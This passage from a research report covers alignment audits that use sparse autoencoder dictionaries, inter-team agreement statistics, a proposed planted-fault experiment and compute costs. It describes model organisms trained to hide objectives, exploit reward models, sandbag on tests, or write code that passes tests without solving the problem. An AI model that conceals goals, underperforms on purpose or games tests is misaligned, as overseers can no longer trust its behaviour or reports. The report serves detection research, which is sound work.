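An auditor who reads transcripts freely is more likely to notice such a problem. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview included some features that its staff had noticed this way, so a rule against adding features during the audit would have narrowed the analysis.

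A fixed choice can also be unsuitable for detecting the fault that the audit targets. If the protocol had required averages over whole conversations, an auditor would have found nothing in the Llama test model. An auditor free to try the replies alone would have found the features, but readers could then ask how many other options the auditor had tried. The researcher partly answers this by reporting that the signal also appeared in separate releases of the data and was absent from a data set about exploiting the reward system rather than concealing it.

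Auditors can keep both kinds of work by exploring freely on one set of prompts, writing down a rule for anything suspicious, and applying that rule to new prompts that nobody has examined. For Larkspur, an auditor who noticed the poor advice would write 100 new questions from customers in debt and 100 matching ones from customers who are not, choose the threshold and decision rule, and give the protocol to the other team. If there is no time for this, auditors can still report the problem, as long as they keep it separate from the planned verdict and explain how they found it.

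As with a dictionary, publishing the protocol too early would let the developer train Larkspur to do well on it. The teams can publish a hash of the protocol before the audit and the full text afterwards. Anyone can then check that the teams did not change the protocol after seeing the results.

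## Measuring whether independent teams reach the same verdict

Teams A and B disagreed about one model, but the supplier can learn little from this one case about how often two such teams would disagree in general, or whether a shared dictionary or protocol would help. To find out, someone has to decide what counts as a match, then give several teams the same set of models and count how often their answers match.

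### Features, explanations and verdicts

Two teams can agree on features, explanations or verdicts. They agree on features if they cite matching ones, ideally with the same effect when ablated. They agree on an explanation if they describe the same behaviour and the same reason for it. They agree on a verdict if they give the same answer to the audit's yes-or-no question. The table shows how teams can agree on one of these but not another for Larkspur.

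| Features | Explanation | Verdict | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Same | Same | The teams cite unrelated features, but both conclude that Larkspur is hiding a price |
| Differ | Differ | Same | Both answer yes, but Team A says Larkspur is hiding a price and Team B says it is hiding an instruction to sell |
| Same | Same | Differ | Both cite "withholding information", but ablation changes 11 replies for Team A and 9 for Team B, and their rule requires 10 |

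Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim a result that holds even though their SAEs learned different features. They studied physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), small networks that learn to solve equations such as the heat equation. For each of six equations, they trained three networks from different seeds, then trained three 512-feature SAEs on each network. After one-to-one matching, the average decoder cosine between SAEs was only 0.33 to 0.37, and fewer than 2% of features had a match above 0.7. Random directions matched the same way in the networks' 128 dimensions would average at most about 0.31, so the dictionaries barely agreed.

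For each physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, Patil and colleagues ablated the feature that tracked it best. They then measured the footprint of the ablation, the smallest share of points in space and time that contained 80% of the change in the network's output. They report that this footprint was stable, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, and conclude that it is a property of the network and not of any one dictionary.

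Their evidence doesn't support this conclusion. The standard deviation compares networks with different seeds, and their published procedure uses only the first SAE for the ablations, so they did not test whether another SAE's features have the same footprint. The table they cite for the small deviations gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, possibly because these include differences between physical quantities. Two footprints could also be the same size but lie in different places.

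Their comparison with control features is also inconsistent. By their definition, a negative value means the chosen feature has a more concentrated effect than similar control features. The values are positive for four of the six equations, but they count these as successes. The study therefore doesn't show that findings based on different dictionaries agree.

Auditors can also have the right features and still miss the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. One behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool gave the agent a useful clue by showing it features for the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the behaviour.

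Comparing explanations requires a judge to decide whether they match. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent make ten guesses about each model and used a language model to decide whether any of them described the planted behaviour. This is a reasonable way to score success, but it could overstate agreement, because two agents could both succeed while ranking different explanations first. Each team should therefore commit to a single explanation for comparison.

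### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Verdicts are the easiest to compare. Suppose Teams A and B audit 20 models, with the following results.

| | Team B flags the model | Team B clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A flags the model | 1 | 1 |
| Team A clears it | 1 | 17 |

Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of models on which the verdicts match. Here it is 18/20, or 90%.

Team B could have reached this high level of agreement without auditing any models. Team A flagged two of the 20 models, so if Team B had simply cleared all 20, the teams would still have agreed on 18.

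Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement expected if each team handed out its own number of flags at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a\,b + (1-a)(1-b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of models that Teams A and B flag. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, each team flags 10% of the models, so $p_e = 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$ and

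$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

If Team B had cleared everything, $p_e$ would be 0.90 and kappa would be 0.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, and it works with any number of teams even if some of them skip some models. For yes-or-no verdicts,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{2\,y_u\,(m_u - y_u)}{m_u - 1}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2\,Y(n-Y)}{n(n-1)}$$

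where $m_u$ is the number of verdicts on model $u$, $y_u$ is how many of them are yes, $n$ is the total number of verdicts and $Y$ is the total number of yeses. Models with only one verdict are left out. The example has 40 verdicts, 4 of them yes, so $D_o = 0.10$, $D_e = 0.185$ and $\alpha = 0.46$.

Kappa is low here because faults are rare. When most models are sound, most of the agreement between two teams comes from clearing sound models, and only a few models test whether the teams recognise the same faults. If the teams had flagged the same 9 models, cleared the same 9 and disagreed on 2 as before, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

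This also makes kappa hard to compare between studies. Suppose each team independently flags 80% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. If half the models are faulty, the teams agree on 79% of them and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% are faulty, the teams agree on 89% but kappa falls to 0.33, even though they flag faulty and sound models at the same rates as before. It therefore helps to report agreement on flags and on clearances separately. In the example with 20 models, the two teams gave 4 flags and 36 clearances in total, and the other team agreed with 2 of the flags (50%) and 34 of the clearances (94%).

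#### How little 20 models can show

With only 20 models, a kappa of 0.44 is very imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to above 1. Kappa can't exceed 1, so the approximation is itself unreliable here. Changing the verdicts on a single model can also change kappa substantially. It would be −0.05 if both teams had cleared the one model they both flagged, and 0.77 if both had flagged one of the two disputed models.

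Raw agreement is also uncertain, with an interval from 68% to 99%. With 200 models in the same proportions, the interval for kappa would narrow to about 0.24 to 0.65. Adding teams can't fully replace adding models, because every team would still be judging the same few faulty models.

### Audits by teams and by agents

The best-known team audit, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, involved only one model. The researchers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected this hidden objective.

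Three of the six pairs of teams therefore agreed, a raw agreement of 50%. Alpha adds no information here because, with only one model, observed and expected disagreement come from the same verdicts. It is 0 if any teams disagree and undefined if none do. The result shows that teams can find a planted objective, but not how often they would agree across models. A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, but new teams can use the replica of the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

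*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used more models but only one audit team. Two of the five models were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities on tests. The team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

The team changed its verdict on three models between the phases. It kept its other two verdicts, which wrongly flagged harmless models. The team had no time to train one of these models, so it had little new evidence about it. Still, anyone who took consistency as a sign of accuracy would have trusted two wrong verdicts.

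The team did not use SAEs, because training them for each model would have taken too long. After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied a released dictionary to the two sandbagging models. They found active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor might have taken as weak evidence of sandbagging. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original model, which was not sandbagging, concerned refusing unethical requests, so an auditor could have flagged that model too.

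Taylor and colleagues were looking at the same features from the same dictionary, and they already knew which models were sandbagging. Even so, they write that they "remain largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been to the team.

Anthropic has also run a blind game with three saboteur models and two harmless ones. A single human auditor, working with an automated agent, made the predictions, so the game could measure accuracy but not agreement between auditors.

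#### Repeated audits by an agent

Automated agents can repeat an audit with no memory of the earlier result. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits. They were comparing the tools, but the repeated runs also show how often audits of the same model agree.

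One of the models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The table shows how many of the 16 runs found this behaviour. The last column, calculated from those counts, gives the share of pairs of runs in which both found the behaviour or both missed it. An activation oracle is a language model that describes activation vectors in words. In scaffolded text completion, a second language model writes many opening passages, which the audited model then continues.

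| Tools | Runs that found the behaviour | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 of 16 | 88% |
| Chat and SAE | 8 of 16 | 47% |
| Chat and activation oracle | 14 of 16 | 77% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 15 of 16 | 88% |

Adding the SAE to chat raised the success rate from 6% to 50% and lowered agreement from 88% to 47%. With chat alone, the runs agreed because nearly all of them missed the behaviour. An evaluation that scored only agreement would have ranked chat alone above chat with the SAE and level with the best tool in the table.

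All 16 runs with the SAE used the same released dictionary, so differences between dictionaries can't explain why half the runs failed. The agent's choice of what to follow up is a more likely explanation. When the agent followed up on the features about regulation and criticism of government, it questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case because the SAE helped, but across the benchmark it provided little benefit for any type of model. All the runs used the same AI model as the investigator, so different teams might agree less. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the false alarm rate can't be calculated from the results. Neither AuditBench nor the sandbagging game varied the dictionary, so we can't tell from them how much agreement auditors lose by training their own dictionaries.

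### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Brain imaging offers much better evidence on what happens when many teams analyse the same data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky choices. Each team used its usual methods to reach a yes-or-no verdict on nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region responded to a particular feature of the task. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

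For one hypothesis, 84% of teams said yes. For each of three others, only 6% did, and for the remaining five, the share was between 21% and 37%. When 37% of teams say yes, two teams picked at random agree only 53% of the time. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

The scans also provide a real example of high raw agreement on rare events. The teams submitted maps marking the points in the brain they judged active. Depending on the hypothesis, a typical pair of maps agreed on 93% to 99% of points, mostly because both left the same points unmarked. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues counted only points that some team had marked, the typical overlap was between 0.00 and 0.06.

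#### Where the teams diverged

Many teams had similar results until late in the analysis. Before applying a threshold, each team had a map of how strongly every point in the brain responded. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had closely correlated maps, but teams within that group still gave different answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suspected that the final steps caused the disagreement, so they applied one threshold method and one definition of each brain region to all the maps. The answers still varied about as much as before.

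This suggests that the Larkspur teams might achieve little by agreeing on a threshold and decision rule if they don't also fix the earlier steps. It is consistent with Mahale's finding that, for circuits, fixing the most influential choice left most of the disagreement in place.

About half of the teams cleaned their scans with the same standard program. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that this choice had no significant effect on how likely teams were to say yes. They didn't test whether teams that used the program agreed more with one another, so the result doesn't rule out that sharing an intermediate step, such as a reference dictionary, would help teams agree.

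Sharing the maps helped find mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were roughly the reverse of most others. Four of them had used a statistical model that failed to separate the response to possible gains from general activity during the task. A list of yes-or-no answers would not have revealed this. Audit teams could likewise publish each feature's activations with their verdicts, so that others can find where two audits diverge.

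#### When the majority may be wrong

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also combined the teams' maps into one analysis, which supported hypotheses 2, 4 and 6 even though most teams had answered no to all three. A weak effect can miss each team's threshold but still be clear when researchers pool the underlying measurements.

This doesn't prove that the majority was wrong, since nobody knows the true answers and all the maps came from the same scans, but it is a good reason for audit teams to pool their scores before counting votes. If five teams each measure a moderate rise in concealment features on the tariff questions, all five could reach a verdict of "no" and miss a signal that is consistent across teams.

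Agreement may also depend on what the teams expect to find. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) describes 38 analyses of brain activity data recorded with near-infrared light. In one data set, at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses. Agreement was lower on hypotheses with weak or inconsistent support in earlier research, and most groups rejected these even though the organisers expected them to be true. An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a new model usually has no earlier research to rely on, so agreement among auditors may be closer to the lower figures.

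### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could compare the remedies directly by randomly assigning teams to different dictionaries and having them audit models for which the correct answers are known. One possible design follows.

The organisers prepare 60 fine-tuned versions of one open model, half of them with a planted fault. AuditBench includes models based on Qwen 3 14B, which would take less compute to study than its main set of 70-billion-parameter models. The other 30 models get similar fine-tuning without a fault, so that teams can't succeed just by detecting fine-tuning. Fifteen of these also get a harmless habit, such as overusing double negatives, which Taylor and colleagues planted to cause false alarms.

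Each audit asks about one named behaviour, such as whether the model secretly favours one country's interests. Answers to a broader question, such as whether the model has any hidden behaviour, would be hard to score because a team could report a real problem that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their base model may have quirks of its own. Before the audits, the organisers check that each planted behaviour appears when it should and that the sound models don't show it.

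The organisers then assign 32 teams at random to four groups of eight. Within each group, teams work in pairs for scoring but don't communicate.

| Group | What each team receives |
|---|---|
| Chat only | No dictionary |
| Shared dictionary | The same dictionary as its partner, with a different one for each pair |
| Own seed | A dictionary from a fresh seed |
| Ensemble | Consensus features that recur in at least three of five fresh seeds |

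All teams can chat with the models. The chat-only group is necessary because some faults are obvious from a conversation. AuditBench's agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Without a chat-only group, the organisers might credit a dictionary for agreement that teams would have reached just by chatting with the models.

Each pair in the shared group gets a different dictionary because a single one could be unusually good or bad by chance. If all eight teams used the same one, the experiment would measure that dictionary's quality instead of the effect of sharing. All the dictionaries should come from the same training configuration, so that the groups differ only in how the seeds are distributed.

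The organisers should run the experiment twice, once with a fixed audit protocol and once with teams free to choose their own analysis. When teams share a dictionary, the fixed version mainly tests how often their verdicts are right, and a script can run it without teams. The free version tests whether sharing a dictionary still makes teams more likely to reach the same verdict when they choose their own prompts and features.

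#### Scoring accuracy together with agreement

For each group, the organisers would report

- the share of faulty models that teams flag,
- the share of sound models that they flag by mistake,
- raw agreement and kappa within pairs, and
- the share of faulty models that both members of a pair miss.

They would also compare the cited features and have judges compare the explanations without knowing which group each came from. This would show whether teams with different dictionaries reach the same verdict for the same reason.

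Because the organisers know which models are faulty, they can also estimate the correlation between two teams' results. For example, if each team flags 70% of the faulty models and the two teams agree on 85% of them, the correlation is about 0.64. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 58%.

With 60 models, half of them flagged, and a kappa of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for one pair of teams is about 0.4 to 0.8. Averaging four pairs narrows the interval somewhat, but less than if each pair had audited different models. A single pair would need to audit about 250 models to narrow it to 0.1 on either side. A team that raises no false alarms on 30 sound models could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 12%.

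Planting faults in half the models makes the estimates more precise, but real audits will probably involve a smaller share of faulty models. The organisers should therefore not tell teams the proportion, and should use the measured detection and false alarm rates to calculate the expected agreement when faults are rarer.

Human teams could not realistically do all these audits. The sandbagging team had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, 32 teams auditing 60 models each would need about 92,000 person-hours. Agents would have to run 1,920 audits, about a sixth of the number in AuditBench. The organisers could base the agents on several AI models, so that the teams don't all share one model's blind spots. They could also have a few human teams repeat the audits on a small subset of the audited models. If the human teams agree much less than the agents do on that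 subset, the agents' results would overstate how much a shared dictionary increases agreement between real audit teams.

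## What each measure costs in compute

The experiment with planted faults would need 52 dictionaries: 4 for the pairs that share one, 8 for the teams with their own seed, and 40 for the eight ensembles. These would take less than 52 times the compute of one dictionary, because a new seed requires training another dictionary but not running the audited model again to collect activation vectors.

### The cost of one dictionary

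Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ FLOP to process one token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. *PULSE* (2026), which uses released SAEs to choose examples for prompts, puts this at 5.2 billion FLOP per token for Gemma 2 2B and 16 billion for Llama 3.1 8B.

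Training a network takes about three times as much, or 6 FLOP per parameter per token, by the standard approximation that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. An SAE with $M$ features on vectors of $n$ numbers has about $2nM$ parameters. For $T$ tokens, the two jobs therefore cost

$$C_{\text{act}} = 2PT, \qquad C_{\text{SAE}} = 12\,nMT$$

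Suppose the Larkspur teams train a dictionary of 131,072 features on one layer of a model with 9 billion parameters, using vectors of 3,584 numbers and 8 billion tokens. Collecting the activations takes $1.44 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and training the dictionary takes $4.5 \times 10^{19}$, about a third as much. A team that reads layer 28 of 42 can stop the model there and use a third less compute for collection, but the estimates below ignore this.

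The ratio of compute between the two jobs is $P/(6nM)$, so training takes a larger share as the dictionary gets wider. For this model, the two jobs take the same compute at about 420,000 features. Wider dictionaries also need more text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. At that rate, a dictionary four times as wide takes about ten times as much compute to train.

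Training can take most of the compute when many dictionaries reuse the same activations. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), generating 52,500 images and extracting their activations took about 11 GPU-hours, while training all the reported SAEs took about 672.

### What sparse kernels save

The 12 in the formula comes from six matrix multiplications, each taking $2nM$ FLOP per token. Five of them mostly multiply by zero, because only about 64 of the 131,072 features are active. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called sparse kernels, that skip the zeros. The encoder's first multiplication stays dense, since the SAE has to compute every feature's value before selecting the largest. If the other five take negligible compute, training takes $2nMT$ FLOP, a sixth of the dense figure, or $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in the Larkspur example.

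Real speedups are smaller because the GPU also spends time moving data. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports training steps up to 2.9 times faster for cross-layer transcoders on 128 GPUs. Dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs made the steps 1.9 times faster even with dense arithmetic, so skipping the zeros contributed only a further factor of about 1.5. More tuning may not add much. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), merging the loss calculation into an existing sparse kernel saved about 5%.

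The savings also depend on the sparsity rule. TopK fixes the number of active features from the start of training, whereas a JumpReLU dictionary may start with many. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that developers of JumpReLU transcoders have therefore begun with dense decoding and switched to sparse decoding once few enough features were active.

### GPU-hours and dollars

An H100, a widely rented NVIDIA GPU, can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but training never uses all of that capacity. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of the peak speed of Google's own chips with a dictionary of 131,072 features. At an assumed 40% of its peak, an H100 does $1.44 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per hour.

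The cloud provider Nebius charges $4.50 per H100-hour on demand, according to Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*. The table uses this price and dense training.

| Job | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the activations | 1.44 × 10²⁰ | 100 | $450 |
| Training one dictionary | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 31 | $140 |
| First dictionary, both jobs | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 131 | $590 |
| Five seeds on the same activations | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 257 | $1,150 |
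| Five seeds, each on its own text | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 657 | $2,950 |

Training five seeds on the same activations costs about twice as much as training one, but all five then learn from the same text. A compromise, which costs about $1,600, is to run the model on 16 billion tokens and train each seed on a random half, so that any two seeds share about half of their text.

The experiment's 52 dictionaries would cost about $11,000 to train if the organisers used one set of activations from the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for all of them, with the same dictionary width and number of tokens as here.

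These are optimistic figures for a small team. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B took about 60 hours on two A800 GPUs, with 500 million tokens each. The file sizes suggest about 16,000 features per SAE. If all 30 shared one pass over the text, the formulas imply that the GPUs ran at about 15% of their peak. At that rate, the costs in the table would be almost three times as high. (Thirty separate full passes would have needed about twice the GPUs' peak speed, so the runs must have saved work somehow.)

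Similar jobs can also take very different amounts of time. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours for an SAE on Qwen3 1.7B and 352 for one on the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, using the same text and the same ratio of features to vector length. A team should time a short run before committing to a budget.

Prices change quickly too. Nebius charged $3.85 until October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. H100 rents have risen 35% since January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved H100s at $4.72 to $5.19, a little more than Nebius charges.

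Availability may be a bigger problem than price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Teams that can tolerate interruptions may pay much less, since Nebius charges from $0.79 per GPU-hour for machines it can reclaim at short notice. SAE training works well on such machines if the team saves its progress often.

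### Storing activations or computing them again

At 32-bit precision, the 8 billion activation vectors take up about 104 tebibytes (TiB). Nebius charges $0.0147 per gibibyte per month for standard storage, so keeping them for a month would cost about $1,570, more than three times the $450 it costs to recompute them. After about nine days, or 17 at 16-bit precision, storing them costs more than recomputing them.

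Lieberum and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for Gemma Scope, calculating that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. Their figures presumably reflect Google's disks and chips, and they note that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure. They say that computing activations during training makes more sense when a team knows in advance which dictionaries it will train.

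A team can train an ensemble of five SAEs with different seeds by running the model once, passing each batch of vectors to all five and then discarding the batch. With the usual optimiser, five dictionaries of this width need roughly 75 gigabytes of memory, and the audited model needs another 18, so the job would not fit on a single 80-gigabyte H100. On a machine with eight H100s, it would take about 32 hours.

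Storing the activations is still useful if a team wants to add seeds later or repeat a run exactly. Sending them to another team is rarely worthwhile, though, because Nebius charges about $1,600 to transfer 104 TiB out of storage. Team B could recompute Team A's activations for less than a third of that, as long as small rounding differences don't matter.

### Labels, quality tests and interventions

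Labelling a dictionary can cost more than training it. Suppose a labelling model with 70 billion parameters processes 2,000 tokens to write each label and another 2,000 to score it. For 131,072 features, this takes $7.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or about $230 at the same utilisation. Labelling every feature from five separate draws would cost $1,150, as much as training five seeds.

Checking that a feature activates whenever its label applies, and only then, takes far more compute than less demanding scores because a scoring model has to predict activations across a lot of text. Gao and colleagues found that doing this with GPT-4 took an extremely large amount of compute, so they used a simpler method that describes features as short word patterns.

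An audit team doesn't have to label every feature. If it chooses 100 features by their activations, five labels for each cost about $1. With a commercial labelling model, the main constraint may be waiting time, since Chanin reports that the speed of label scoring depended mostly on how fast OpenAI's service responded.

Whoever releases a dictionary also needs compute to test its quality. Chanin used about 84 H100-hours to train 16 SAEs on language models and an estimated 500 to 650 to evaluate them. Most of the evaluation time went to testing each SAE at 11 or 28 points during training. Testing only the finished dictionary would take a few hours.

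Comparing five seeds by nearest matches takes little compute, because a GPU can calculate the cosines between two of these dictionaries in under a second. One-to-one matching is much slower. Matching all ten pairs of seeds could take more than a week on one processor, judging by the time Song and colleagues needed for dictionaries half as wide.

Intervention tests take very little compute once the team has chosen a feature. Answering 100 tariff questions with and without ablation, at 500 tokens each, takes only seconds of arithmetic. GPUs generate text less efficiently than they process input, but the test should still finish within minutes. Ablating every feature in the dictionary on all 100 questions would take at least 82 GPU-hours, nearly as many as collecting the activations. Selecting features therefore reduces the compute an audit needs, though it also introduces disagreement.

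### Scaling up to a whole suite

Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute to produce the Gemma Scope suite. In its announcement of the suite, Google put the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the first estimate comes to over $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The second comes to about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, since Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens.

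The cost model is consistent with both. Applying $12nMT$ to every dictionary in the suite, with about five sparsity levels for each, gives $5.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At the prices above, training the whole suite on rented H100s would cost roughly $200,000.

Nearly all of this compute goes to training dictionaries. One pass of each Gemma 2 model over the text supplies vectors for all its layers, and these passes add up to only about $10^{21}$ FLOP, less than 2% of the total. Reusing activations therefore saves little when a releaser adds seeds to a whole suite. Training every dictionary with five seeds would take about 220,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million. This is nearly five times as much as one seed would take, and roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. Sparse kernels could in theory reduce the cost to below $200,000, but the measured speedups suggest a smaller saving.

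Storage could cost more than training. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which would cost around $310,000 a month to store at Nebius's list price. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained more than a trillion parameters. They do not report total compute, so the five-seed estimate here uses the first Gemma Scope suite.

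Dictionaries that span several layers take even more compute. McDougall and colleagues note that their compute grows with the square of the number of layers without sparse kernels, and roughly in proportion to the number of layers with them. To save more time, they initialized these dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. An ensemble built this way would need different single-layer dictionaries for each seed, or its members would all start with the same features.

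A releaser could instead add seeds only where auditors are most likely to look. Five seeds for one width and sparsity level at four layers of Gemma 2 9B would cost about $3,300. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 follow the same pattern.

### What releasers and auditors pay

The table uses the 9-billion-parameter example unless a row refers to the whole suite. Costs exclude storage and staff.

| Measure | Cost to the releaser | Cost to each auditor |
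|---|---|---|
| Reference dictionary, one layer | $590 | A 3.8-gigabyte download |
| Reference dictionaries, whole suite | About $200,000 | Download only |
| Published configuration | Almost nothing beyond the original run | $590 for one fresh seed, $1,860 for ten on the same text |
| Deterministic retraining | $600 to $4,000 | The same again to repeat the run |
| Five seeds, one layer | $1,150 on shared text, $2,950 on separate text | Download only, or the same cost if the auditor trains them |
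| Five seeds, whole suite | About $1 million | Download only |
| Single-run stability prediction | A few small dictionaries, to fit the classifier | Under $1 |
| Five labels per feature | $1,150 for the whole dictionary | Nothing if published, about $1 for 100 chosen features |

The range for deterministic retraining comes from applying the slowdowns reported for language models, from 2% to a factor of 6.8, to both jobs. An auditor who only has to repeat the run on one GPU of the same type should see a slowdown near the lower end.

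Single-run prediction takes little compute because Lim and colleagues compute their six statistics from 1.31 million tokens, which the 9-billion-parameter model can process in about a minute. Rare features need more text, but even for a feature active on one token in 100,000, about 10 million tokens would be enough, and the model could process them in less than ten minutes. The classifier has only been tested on much smaller models, and running two extra seeds to check it on this one would cost about $280.

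A public suite moves most of the cost from auditors to its developer. If 20 audit firms each trained five seeds for the same layer, they would spend a total of $23,000 on work the developer could do once for $1,150. If the developer publishes only a configuration, it pays almost nothing, and every firm that wants a fresh dictionary pays to train its own.

Compute is unlikely to be the largest expense in a single-layer audit. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the team spent 48 person-hours on each model. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $2,400, twice the cost of five seeds on shared text. The electricity supplier would also have to pay for anything specific to Larkspur. Adapting a released dictionary with 400 million tokens of Larkspur's replies would take about seven GPU-hours, or $30, plus the cost of generating the replies.

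### Auditors without access to the weights

For a closed model, the developer has to collect the activations. Suppose the model has 500 billion active parameters and activation vectors of 16,384 numbers (both figures are invented). Collecting vectors for 8 billion tokens would cost about $25,000, and training a dictionary of a million features would add $5,200 per seed. Collecting the activations is the larger expense, so extra seeds are relatively cheap if the developer collects them only once.

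Much larger dictionaries would change this. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens for GPT-4, and even they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. On the invented model, a dictionary of that size would cost about $410,000 per seed with dense training, and a developer could reasonably object to paying for five seeds.

Auditors still have to label the features and analyse the results, which they can do on their own machines if the developer returns the feature activations and the matching text. But every ablation needs another run of the model, so the developer controls how many ablations auditors can run and how soon. Team B could check Team A's finding on an open model by training a dictionary with a new seed for a few hundred dollars. If the model is closed, Team B would have to ask the company under audit to train the dictionary, and either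 pay for the training or persuade the company to cover it.
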